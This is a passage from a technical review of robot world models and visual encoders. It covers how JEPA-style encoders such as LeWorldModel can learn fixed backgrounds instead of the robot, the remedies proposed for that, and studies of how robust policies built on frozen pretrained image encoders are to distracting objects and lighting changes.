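Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions. The encoder turns each image into a latent state $z_t$ of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the last few latent states and actions and forecasts the next latent state, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. The loss has two terms:

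$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

SIGReg keeps the encoder from collapsing by penalizing latent states that don't look like random draws from a 192-dimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction. This is hard to check directly in so many dimensions, so SIGReg projects the latent states in a training batch, $Z$, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one depart from a one-dimensional bell curve. The penalty is large if all the latent states sit at one point.

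To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal, $x_g$. It then looks for the actions that minimise

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the latent state that the predictor expects after $H$ steps and $z_g$ is the encoded goal. The search begins with random action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats. The robot carries out the first part of the winning plan, and the system plans again from the new image. The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

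Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target pose; in PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place; in OGBench Cube, a robot arm moves a cube; and in TwoRoom, a dot travels between two rooms. LeWorldModel did worse than two rival models only on TwoRoom, the simplest of the four. Maes and colleagues suggest that so little varies in TwoRoom that the encoder has difficulty spreading its features over a 192-dimensional bell curve. SIGReg pushes the features to vary whether or not the task does, which becomes a bigger problem when the background can supply the variation.

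In tests with unexpected events, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but an abrupt change in an object's colour had no significant effect. The colour result looks like a sign of robustness, although the model had not trained with backgrounds that vary between episodes.

### How an encoder can ignore the robot at no cost

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) argues briefly that fixed backgrounds are dangerous. The argument concerns VICReg, an older regulariser that requires each latent number to vary enough across a batch and different latent numbers to be uncorrelated.

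Suppose each episode has its own background of random noise that stays fixed throughout, and the encoder copies some of the noise values into the latent state and leaves out everything else. The latent state then never changes within an episode, so a predictor that repeats its input makes no errors. Each latent number varies enough because the noise differs between episodes, and the latent numbers are uncorrelated because the noise values are independent of each other. Every term of the loss is therefore zero, although the latent state contains nothing about the robot.

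Replacing VICReg with SIGReg doesn't help. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of the result, in which the background need not be bell-shaped noise. If the background varies continuously between episodes, some function of it has whatever distribution the regulariser targets, so no regulariser that checks only the distribution of individual latent states can rule out this solution. The regulariser has to compare latent states from different moments of the same episode.

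Such an encoder is useless for planning. If the goal image has the same background as the current one, both have the same latent state, and the predictor outputs that same state whatever the robot does. Every plan, including doing nothing, then has a predicted distance of zero from the goal in latent space.

RePo's bottleneck also penalises a fixed background very little, but it has no term that rewards the encoder for recording one. In a JEPA, the regulariser requires the latent state to vary widely, and a fixed background provides variation that is trivial to predict.

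### A dot on still and changing noise

The 2022 experiments tested the argument with a blurred dot in 28-by-28-pixel images. Each sequence had 17 frames, and the action at each step was the dot's displacement. The researchers added either random pixel noise or small photographs to the background. In one condition the background changed every frame, and in the other it changed only between sequences. They trained each method on a million sequences and tuned its settings separately for every kind and strength of noise.

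All the methods located the dot well when the background changed in every frame. When the background was fixed, the two JEPAs failed despite the tuning. A model that redrew the image succeeded with both kinds of background, as long as the noise was no more than one and a half times as bright as the dot. This is better than Dreamer's results with video backgrounds would suggest, but a dot on a tiny image is much easier to redraw than a robot. Unlike the JEPAs, the redrawing model needed new settings to handle changing noise.

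A second experiment removed the noise and used three dots, each in its own colour channel. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still throughout each sequence. The table gives the error of a linear probe for each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
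| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Redrawing the image | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The JEPA with VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an encoder with random weights, so training had removed information about that dot's position. Limited capacity can't be the whole reason, because the latent state had 512 numbers and the three dots have only six coordinates in total. The encoder probably filled the latent state with many different functions of the stationary dot's position, all of which are perfectly predictable.

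Inverse dynamics failed in the opposite way. It kept the controlled dot and lost the stationary one.

### When training prefers the background

A solution with zero loss is possible, but training might still find a better one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how low the prediction loss can go for different kinds of content, and prove that it can reach zero only if the present latent state and the action fully determine the next latent state. A still picture on a television meets this condition, as does an arm that responds to commands in exactly the same way every time. A cube that sometimes slips doesn't, because its next position is partly random, and neither do passers-by.

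The loss is therefore lower when the encoder represents the still background than when it represents the cube, but it is the same for the background and an arm that follows commands perfectly. The theorem doesn't determine which of those two an encoder will learn. In practice, encoders tend to learn the background. One plausible reason is that a predictor can learn to repeat its input much sooner than it can learn how an arm responds to each command.

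Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, observed this during training. They built a simple game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti beneath drifting clouds, trained LeWorldModel on it, and used a probe to track the dinosaur's height throughout training. The probe's error, on a scale where 1 means no useful information, fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps. By 20,000 steps it had risen back to 1 and it did not fall again, though the training loss showed no sign of a problem.

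The theorem also explains why LeWorldModel works on its original tasks. If the background is identical in every episode, an encoder that records only the background gives every image the same latent state, and SIGReg penalises that heavily.

Backgrounds that are neither still nor completely random are partly predictable. If a feature has a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between one step and the next, the best linear forecast has an average squared error of $1 - \rho^2$. That is 0 for a still background, about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.99 and 1 for noise redrawn at every step. Longer steps raise the error. If the model uses only every fifth frame, a correlation of 0.99 per frame becomes 0.95 per step, and the error rises to about 0.10.

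H-JEPA uses this effect by stacking several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a navigation task, a distractor moved smoothly but occasionally jumped to a random place. Its position was harder to read from the higher levels, where a prediction was more likely to span a jump, while the agent's position remained easy to read. A still background is equally predictable over any span, so predicting further ahead doesn't remove it.

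### Features that help to predict each other

Judging each feature by its own predictability can still give the wrong answer. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA selects a whole set of features at once. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values of the features in set $S$ at time $t$. Among all the sets that exactly fill the latent state, they show that an ideally trained encoder keeps the one with the largest

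$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

This is the mutual information between the set's present values and its own next values.

Suppose the latent state has room for two bits. A traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides or stops at the next step depending on the light's present colour. Alone, each scores zero, because the light's next colour is unpredictable and the cyclist's present movement doesn't help predict the next one. Together they score one bit, because the light's colour determines what the cyclist does next. An encoder can therefore have a reason to keep an unpredictable light. But a still background with four versions scores two bits, which is more than the light and cyclist score together.

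The proof assumes that the latent state is too small to hold everything, that its distribution is exactly a bell curve, and that prediction errors also follow a bell curve. Levy and colleagues tested the theory by training small JEPAs, with only three latent numbers, on collages of photographs. In one test, a random light influenced which of two photographs would be replaced next. The stronger its influence, the more accurately a probe could read the light from the latent state, although the light never became more predictable.

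In another test, two pairs of photographs competed for space in the encoder's representation. When Levy and colleagues made one pair more predictable, the encoder recorded the other pair less well, even though that pair had not changed. So adding a predictable object to a scene can make an encoder lose information about something unrelated.

These JEPAs received no actions. By the same theory, telling the predictor what the robot will do next makes the robot's movements more predictable, and so more likely to be encoded. But at best this makes the robot as predictable as a still background. LeWorldModel does receive actions, and they don't stop it from favoring fixed backgrounds.

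According to the theory, backgrounds that change at random also pose a risk, although JEPAs otherwise handle them well. A JEPA drops anything that is unpredictable and doesn't help predict anything else, even if it matters to the task. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ayan Pendharkar in which a randomly changing cue showed which action would earn a reward. The reward was not part of the training loss, and the cue could barely be read from the latent state.

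### Coloured bars and a wooden table

Two groups tested LeWorldModel with distractors in 2026. In the *CF-JEPA* experiments, two coloured rectangles slid along the edges of the image, each at its own constant speed, without covering anything important. All the models were trained with the rectangles in view. The table gives the share of successful attempts. "Sensorimotor" is short for Sensorimotor World Models, Ivashkov and colleagues' method.

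| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | Sensorimotor, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWorldModel, bars | Sensorimotor, bars | CF-JEPA, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The clean scores for LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Models come from their own papers, so comparing either model's clean and distracted scores means comparing results from two research groups. LeWorldModel's drop is far too large to be explained by a difference between groups.

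A second experiment with a different distractor gave almost the same result. Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds with a photograph of wood, using a different crop for each episode and keeping it still throughout. LeWorldModel then succeeded in 5 percent of attempts on Reacher, 4 percent on PushT, 44 percent on the cube task and 29 percent on TwoRoom.

The bars move 3 to 18 pixels per step in an image 224 pixels wide, so they are not slow. But their colour never changes, and the predictor can infer their speed from the last few latent states. This fits the theories based on predictability better than the older description of JEPAs as tending to learn slow features.

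The failure with the bars also differs from the zero-loss argument, in which the latent states still fill the whole bell curve. The CF-JEPA experiments measured the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which the latent states vary. On Reacher, it fell from 48 without bars to 2 with them. LeWorldModel had therefore lost the arm without satisfying SIGReg, and its latent states had also nearly collapsed in the ordinary sense.

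### Inferring the action

Sensorimotor World Models drop SIGReg and prevent collapse with a one-step inverse dynamics loss, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the action that a small network infers:

$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \hat{a}_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss blocks the solution in which the latent states contain only the background. Such states are the same before and after every action, so the network can do no better than predict the average action for that background. Its error is the variance that remains in the actions, which is 1 if each part of the action has a variance of 1 and the background carries no information about the action. They weight the loss by 50, so in that case an encoder that ignores the robot incurs a penalty of 50.

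As with AC-State, this protection weakens if the actions can be inferred from the background. The loss only ensures that the latent state includes the robot, so the latent state can still include the background too.

With two bars in view, Sensorimotor World Models matched its clean-image performance on every task except Reacher, where success fell to 0.10. Reacher's arm is thin and covers few pixels, which may make it hard for the encoder to capture. On clean images, the method scored 0.20 lower than LeWorldModel on Reacher and 0.13 lower on PushT, but higher on the other two tasks.

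Karmann and colleagues found another drawback when they trained it on the video game *Pong*. The encoder recorded the two bats, which the actions controlled, but not the ball or the score. LeWorldModel with its default settings recorded only the score. A much larger weight on SIGReg helped LeWorldModel record the bats, ball and score in *Pong*, but similar tuning did not fix the problem in two more complicated games.

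### Splitting the latent state

CF-JEPA keeps SIGReg and divides the latent state into a controllable part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part $z^u$ of 64. A separate predictor forecasts each part, and only the one for $z^c$ receives the action. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{inv}} + L_{\text{adv}} + 0.09\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$$

$L_{\text{inv}}$ trains the encoder to make the action predictable from $z^c$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ discourages action information in $z^u$ by training a network to predict the action from $z^u$ and the encoder to make that network fail. The planner uses only $z^c$. The idea is that encoding the bars in $z^u$ can provide the variation SIGReg requires without harming planning.

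CF-JEPA was the only one of the three models that still worked on Reacher with the bars, with a success rate of 0.48. A decoder trained on its frozen latent states redrew the arm clearly from $z^c$ but only as a blur from $z^u$. The decoder could not recover the arm at all from the latent states of the other two models.

The difference grew as the researchers added more bars. With 64 bars on PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57 percent of attempts and Sensorimotor World Models in 27 percent. With 32 bars on TwoRoom, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Some training runs of Sensorimotor World Models collapsed completely, while others got only somewhat worse.

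On clean images, CF-JEPA scored 0.25 lower than LeWorldModel on Reacher and 0.18 lower on PushT. It did better on PushT with the bars (0.87) than without them (0.78). According to the researchers, this is because a clean PushT scene contains nothing uncontrollable, but SIGReg still requires $z^u$ to vary, so the encoder moves some information about the block into $z^u$, where the planner can't use it. When the bars are present, $z^u$ can encode them instead, and the information about the block can stay in $z^c$.

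Two checks support this. Probes read the block's position and angle more accurately from $z^c$ in the model trained with bars. That model also scored 0.87 on clean images, so the improvement came from its training and not from having bars in view during the test. CF-JEPA also scored slightly higher with bars on the cube task, 0.85 against 0.81, but the difference could be chance.

The cube task is a poor test of vision. The robot receives commands for the position of its hand, and a built-in controller works out the joint movements, so a plan needs little more than the location of the goal. The success rate stayed the same even when the researchers covered the whole scene or pointed the camera away from the robot. As with the simulated robots that could walk without vision, a good score is weak evidence of what the encoder extracts from the camera images during the task.

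They therefore added a task in which the arm carries a cube to a goal under direct control of its joints, so the model has to detect how the arm is bent. With 16 bars and a tolerance of 6 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, Sensorimotor World Models in 79 and LeWorldModel in 55. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the success rates fell to 35, 22 and 21 percent. The advantage of the split is clearer when the task needs precision, although CF-JEPA's scores varied more between training runs.

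The loss allows $z^c$ to encode the bars as well, because no term keeps distractors out of it. The adversary only keeps information about the robot out of $z^u$. The method relies on the inverse dynamics loss to make $z^c$ encode enough information about the robot.

### Predicting what changed between two frames

Subtracting one frame from the next removes most of a fixed background. The 2022 paper suggested feeding such difference images to the encoder, but warned that this would also remove useful things that stand still. MotionJEPA, the method of Karmann and colleagues, uses them only as a training target. A second encoder turns the difference image into a vector $d_t$, and a small network has to predict that vector from the latent states before and after:

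$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert \hat{d}_t - d_t \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(d)$$

The last term stops $d_t$ from collapsing, so $d_t$ has to encode what changed. The latent states must then contain enough information to reconstruct $d_t$. Unlike inverse dynamics, this method needs no record of the actions, and it covers moving things that the robot doesn't control. In *Pong*, MotionJEPA encoded the ball, the bats and the score.

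The next table gives success rates in percent with the wood background, for goals 25 steps away. The version with SIGReg over time tests latent states from different moments together, so an encoder whose output stays constant within an episode produces repeated values that the test can detect.

| Method | Cube | PushT | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 |
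| LeWorldModel, SIGReg over time | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 80.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 86.4 |

MotionJEPA's lead over inverse dynamics comes almost entirely from Reacher. The lead was larger for goals 50 steps away, where MotionJEPA averaged 70.3 percent and inverse dynamics averaged 59.3 percent. Removing SIGReg from the latent state, so that the state is trained only to describe changes, lowered MotionJEPA's 25-step mean to 65.4 percent.

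Probes on Reacher showed what information each method kept. Inverse dynamics lost the stationary target, with an average error of 0.125. LeWorldModel kept the target much better, with an error of 0.052, but lost the arm. MotionJEPA kept both, with an error of 0.046 for the target, though a linear probe could not recover the target from its latent state.

The method suits still backgrounds but might do badly with moving ones. A film on a television changes in every frame, so it appears in the difference image along with the robot, and the loss would train the encoder to record it. Karmann and colleagues tested planning only with the wood texture.

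### Videos of real robots

The difference between one fixed scene and many is greatest in recordings from real rooms. DROID is a collection of videos of people operating robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next. When Zhang and colleagues trained their models on it, 75 percent of the variation in the latent states was between episodes, compared with 28 percent on the cube task, which has a single scene.

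They could not run the plans on a robot, so they compared the planned path of the hand with the path the human operator had chosen. A perfect match scores 100 percent, and an arm that does not move scores 0. LeWorldModel with an inverse dynamics loss reached about 31 percent. Without that loss, the model stopped responding to the actions in all fifteen training runs. Increasing the weight of SIGReg sixteenfold delayed the decline from about the 7th pass through the data to the 48th, but did not prevent it. These runs already applied SIGReg over time, the variant that had helped with the wood background. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this variant penalises a constant latent state, but only weakly.

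The inverse dynamics loss was not enough by itself either. Without SIGReg, the latent states collapsed to between 1 and 14 effective dimensions out of 384, whatever the loss's weight, and the plans were worse than not moving. Sensorimotor World Models work without SIGReg in simulators, so both terms may be necessary here because the scenes are more varied.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the latent state for changing from one frame to the next, a remedy that needs no action labels. This kept the predictor responsive to the actions, but the best version finished at only 2 percent. The reward applies to any change, so an encoder can earn it by recording unpredictable movement as easily as by recording the arm.

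## Robot policies built on frozen pretrained image encoders

Most of the encoders described so far learned from recordings of the robot's own task. Many researchers instead take an encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs or videos, freeze it so that its weights no longer change, and train a policy on its output. The policy then needs few demonstrations, sometimes only ten, because it doesn't have to learn to process images from scratch. But it often doesn't cope well with a new room, even though the encoder has trained on far more backgrounds and kinds of lighting than one robot could record.

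### How irrelevant content reaches the policy

The policy usually learns by imitation. Each step of a demonstration supplies an image $x$, the robot's joint readings $p$ and the operator's action $a$, and training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \pi(f(x), p) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ but not the encoder $f$, so what $f$ preserves from an image depends on its original training. If it was trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object, its output will represent a mug on the table as readily as the cube the robot has to push.

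The usual way of passing this description to the policy makes the problem worse. A vision transformer, the most common type of encoder in this work, produces one token for each image patch, typically 196 in all. Many policies receive only a summary of the whole image, such as the average of the tokens. Suppose the cube covers 4 patches and a new mug covers 12. If each object changes the tokens it covers by about the same amount, adding the mug shifts the average about three times as much as removing the cube would.

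Nothing in training teaches the policy to ignore that shift. If no demonstration contains a mug, training never corrects the weights that respond to mugs. Similarly, the cart in the earlier example reacted to a cloud that was absent from its training films.

### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, five in a kitchen (such as opening a microwave) and five on a tabletop (such as hammering a nail). They trained a small network on ten demonstrations for every combination of task, camera position (two) and random seed (three), which gave 60 policies per encoder.

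They then tested every policy, without further training, in ten altered versions of its scene, for a total of 9,000 evaluations. Some versions had different lighting, some had different textures on the objects or surroundings, and some had one, three or nine extra household objects.

Four of the encoders were designed for robots: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. They were trained largely on videos of people handling objects, which resemble a robot's task more than ordinary photographs do. Most of the others were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million varied photographs. R3M and VIP did very well in the original scenes, but the best of the four robot encoders ranked only seventh overall. In the altered scenes, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs beat both R3M and MVP.

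DINO, an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels, outperformed R3M, VIP and the larger MVP with new lighting and new textures in both simulators, and with extra objects in the kitchen but not on the tabletop. Burns and colleagues note that their average over one, three and nine extra objects favours encoders that already do well in the original scene. Several encoders trained on ImageNet without labels lost less performance than R3M and VIP as the number of objects grew.

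Good performance in the original scene did not guarantee good performance in altered scenes. With the smaller MVP encoder, the success rate fell from 39.86 percent in the original scene to an average of 6.63 percent in the altered ones.

When the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on the kitchen tasks, with 25 demonstrations instead of ten, those not designed for manipulation still outperformed the robot encoders. Freezing therefore does not fully explain the robot encoders' poor results.

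### Attention that outlines objects

Neither more data nor more relevant data explained the ranking, but Burns and colleagues found a property of the vision transformers' attention that did. These networks have a summary token that collects information from the patch tokens in each layer, and attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. In some encoders, the patches with high weights form the outline of an object, although the network was not trained to find outlines.

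To measure this, the researchers averaged the summary token's attention over the last layer's attention heads (parallel sets of weights), enlarged the result to the size of the image and compared it with hand-drawn object outlines in a standard set of photographs. The score is the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ is the region the attention marks as the object, and $B$ is the region inside the hand-drawn outline. The index is 1 when the two match perfectly. Suppose the object covers 100 pixels and the attention marks 120, of which 80 are on the object. The two regions cover $100 + 120 - 80 = 140$ pixels, so the index is $80/140$, or about 0.57. If the attention also marks 60 pixels of a neighbouring box, the index falls to $80/200 = 0.40$.

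Encoders with a higher index generally had higher success rates in the altered scenes, including those with many extra objects. In one example from the paper, adding distractors reduced success by 37 percent with an encoder that outlines objects and by 85 percent with one that Burns and colleagues classed as not doing so. The index requires no robot data or policy training, so it is an easy way to screen encoders.

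They compared it with three older measures. ImageNet accuracy is how well a linear layer on top of the encoder classifies photographs. Shape bias is how often such a classifier follows an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes.

| Measure | Encoders compared | Relation to success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the original scene | 15 | Positive, with large exceptions |
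| ImageNet accuracy | 7 vision transformers, 3 convolutional networks | Weak for vision transformers |
| Shape bias | 7 vision transformers, 3 convolutional networks | Weak for vision transformers, strong for convolutional networks |
| Jaccard index | 10 vision transformers | Strong |

The comparison between these metrics is uneven. The strong result for shape bias in convolutional networks comes from only three networks. The correlation for the Jaccard index also includes three more vision transformers than the correlations for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias. All three learned by masked autoencoding (filling in hidden parts of an image), and they include both MVP encoders. If these three have both low Jaccard scores and fragile policies, including them could strengthen the correlation considerably.

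### A real screwdriver, and the limits of a correlation

Burns and colleagues checked the result on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. Using 50 demonstrations, they trained one policy from MVP and one from MoCo-v3, an encoder of the same size with a high Jaccard index. They then tested the policies with the screwdriver in a new place and the light coming from a different direction. The MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, whereas the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it badly.

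This is weak confirmation. If the two policies were equally good, all four successes would come from the same policy about 9 percent of the time by chance. The researchers give no scores for the original lighting and positions, so the MVP policy may have performed poorly under those conditions too. The encoders also seem not to have been frozen, since the pretrained weights were the starting point for a method that normally trains the encoder along with the policy.

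The larger problem is that the 15 encoders differ in many ways at once. DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained with heavy image augmentation, such as colour changes and blurring, while the MVP encoders were trained with none. Augmentation could produce both good outlines and robust policies, in which case improving the outlines by some other means might not help. Settling this would take an experiment that varies only how well an encoder outlines objects.

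Other studies have found different predictors of task success. Chen, Pang and Stadie (2025), in *Thoughts and Lessons on Using Visual Foundation Models for Manipulation*, compared eleven encoders on 21 tasks and found that success correlated strongly with how well the features preserve edges and keypoints. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports that how accurately one can recover the simulator's state from the features is also a good predictor. These correlations concern task success in general, so they don't contradict the earlier result about altered scenes. But they show how easily several properties can correlate with success across a small set of encoders.

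The Jaccard index also doesn't indicate which object matters for the task. An encoder that outlines the cube well will probably outline the mug well too, and the policy still has to learn to use one and ignore the other.

### Attentive Feature Aggregation

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, leave the encoder frozen and change how the policy reads it. Their method, AFA, replaces the summary of the whole image with a weighted average of the patches, and it learns the weights from the demonstrations. If the rows of $F$ are the patch tokens, the policy receives

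$$\mathrm{AFA}(q, F) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

The query $q$ is a $d_k$-dimensional vector that stays the same for every image once training ends. The matrix $W_K$ converts each patch token into a key, and the dot product of the query and the key is that patch's score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and $W_V$ determines what information each patch contributes. The imitation loss trains $q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ along with the policy. Constant patches of tabletop don't help predict the action, so training tends to shift weight to patches that do. For vision transformers, AFA runs 12 such queries in parallel, each on its own portion of the dimensions.

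Take the image with 196 patches again and suppose that the cube's 4 patches each score 5 and the rest score 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148$, the cube receives

$$\frac{4 \times 148}{4 \times 148 + 192} \approx 76\%$$

of the weight, compared with 2 percent in a plain average. A mug whose 12 patches also score 0 would then have little influence. But if they happened to score 5, the mug would receive 70 percent of the weight and the cube only 23. The demonstrations contain no mugs, so nothing trains the query to reject them. The method works only if the query becomes specific enough that unfamiliar objects don't match it.

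In simulation, AFA usually seems to make policies more robust to changes in lighting and table texture. Tsagkas and colleagues tested 14 encoders on ten tabletop tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task, and then randomised the lighting or the texture of the table. AFA gave the highest success in the altered scenes for all but three encoders, and in some cases it tripled the success rate. In the original scenes it raised the average only from 63.1 to 66.4 percent, so the improvement comes mainly from robustness rather than from better control in general.

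Two established ways of condensing patches did not achieve this. Spatial softmax, which reduces each feature to the image position where it is strongest, helped slightly in the original scenes, but for most encoders it did worse than the plain summary in altered ones. TokenLearner also learns attention weights, but computes them from the current image without a fixed query. It did poorly in both settings, and Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that its weights become unpredictable when the image looks unfamiliar.

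They also measured the attention of the vision transformers on the demonstrations. Success in altered scenes correlated positively with the share of attention on the robot and the relevant objects ($\rho = 0.81$) and negatively with the attention's entropy ($\rho = -0.87$), which is high when attention spreads over the whole image. These are again correlations across models. Unlike the 15-encoder study, though, the AFA experiments also changed the reading step while keeping the encoder and demonstrations the same, and this made the attention more focused and the policy more robust.

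A real robot arm had to pick up a small blue box and drop it into a tin. The researchers collected 60 demonstrations on an uncluttered table and used DINOv3, a newer encoder. In testing, they scattered up to seven everyday objects around the box. A second robot, which pushed an object across a table, was tested with extra objects and lighting changes. Scores are percentages, with half credit for picking up the box.

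| Policy | Box, clear table | Box, extra objects | Pushing, original scene | Pushing, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 87.5 | 17.5 | 80 | 0 |
| AFA | 85.0 | 75.0 | 80 | 100 |

Each score for the box comes from 20 attempts. With the plain summary, the policy failed even when there was only one extra object. The pushing test was much smaller, with 26 attempts in total. The difference between its scores, 100 in the altered scene and 80 in the original, is probably due to chance.

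### Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training

The encoder can also learn to favour relevant content before anyone chooses a task. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called CAIP on about 32,000 hours of first-person human video and 88 hours from a robot. CAIP learns to match each image with what the hands do next. R3M and MVP used similar video, but their training did not include these movements.

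For each image, the training data include the positions and orientations of 42 points on the two hands over the next 64 frames, or roughly two seconds. One network turns the image and a written instruction into a vector $z_i$, and another turns the movement into a vector $m_j$. Both vectors have length 1. Training then minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \ln \sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i \cdot m_j + b)\big)$$

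where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $t$ and $b$ are learned constants, and $y_{ij}$ is $1$ if the image and movement belong together and $-1$ otherwise. With a batch size $B$ of 32,768, each image has one correct movement and 32,767 wrong ones. The encoder has to record the hands and the objects they are about to touch in order to pick out the right one. It can still benefit from the background, though, because a sink makes washing movements more likely.

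After pretraining, the researchers discarded the movement network, froze the encoder and trained a separate policy for each task on a two-armed robot with human-like hands. Most tasks had 200 demonstrations. The policy was a transformer designed to have 0.8 billion parameters, far more than the small networks in the earlier studies. Across six tasks, CAIP averaged 76 percent, while SigLIP 2, the best of eight other encoders, averaged 43 percent.

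They then changed the scene for three of the tasks without retraining the policies. They added a bulb that cast extra shadows, dimmed the normal lighting, or put a red book and a colourful toy tower among the objects. The table gives success rates in percent from 12 attempts per cell, with partial credit on the soap and shorts tasks. Qwen3.5 is the image encoder of a general vision-language model.

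| Task | Encoder | Original | Added lamp | Dimmed | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | Qwen3.5 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| | MVP | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| | CAIP | 75 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Dispense soap | Qwen3.5 | 73 | 58 | 56 | 60 |
| | MVP | 94 | 8 | 40 | 13 |
| | CAIP | 100 | 94 | 75 | 85 |
| Fold shorts | Qwen3.5 | 27 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| | MVP | 54 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| | CAIP | 69 | 35 | 21 | 40 |
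| Average | Qwen3.5 | 36 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| | MVP | 52 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| | CAIP | 81 | 51 | 43 | 53 |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every condition, but it was not clearly the least sensitive to changes. It kept 63 percent of its original average success rate with the added lamp, 53 percent in dim light and 65 percent with the two objects, while Qwen3.5 kept 62, 67 and 79 percent. Sharma and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 had less room to fall because its original success rate was lower. Even so, much of CAIP's advantage in the altered scenes seems to come from its higher original success rate.

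CAIP started from the weights of SigLIP 2, but the robustness test didn't include SigLIP 2, so the results don't show whether learning from hand movements made the encoder more robust or whether SigLIP 2 was already as robust. The dimming is also hard to compare with other studies, because the paper describes it only as a reduced intensity. Cowling found that a camera's automatic exposure can cancel most of such a change, although CAIP's losses suggest that the images did change noticeably.

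### Relevance in the encoder and in the reading step

Pretraining happens before the task is known, so it can teach an encoder that hands and handled objects tend to matter, but not that a particular task needs the cube rather than the mug. The reading step can learn this because it trains on demonstrations of the task. It also takes much less compute to train, since it adds only one small layer, whereas the main CAIP encoder was trained on 128 GPUs. But it has to be retrained for each policy, while one pretrained encoder can serve many tasks.

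A good reading step can't recover details that the encoder has dropped. AFA did not improve on the plain summary for CLIP, which was trained to match whole images with captions, or for a vision transformer trained to classify whole images. Encoders trained to fill in hidden patches benefited most, presumably because that training makes each patch token informative. MVP was also trained this way, so some of its fragility in the 15-encoder study may have come from reading it through a single embedding rather than from a lack of usable information in its patches.

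The same problem affects the CAIP comparison. The policies received all the patch tokens from CAIP and Qwen3.5 but only the summary token from MVP. Sharma and colleagues chose the option that gave the best policy for each encoder, but they don't report doing so on altered scenes. MVP's collapse could be due to its pretraining, the summary token or both. Testing each encoder with each option, as Tsagkas and colleagues did in simulation, would separate the two effects.

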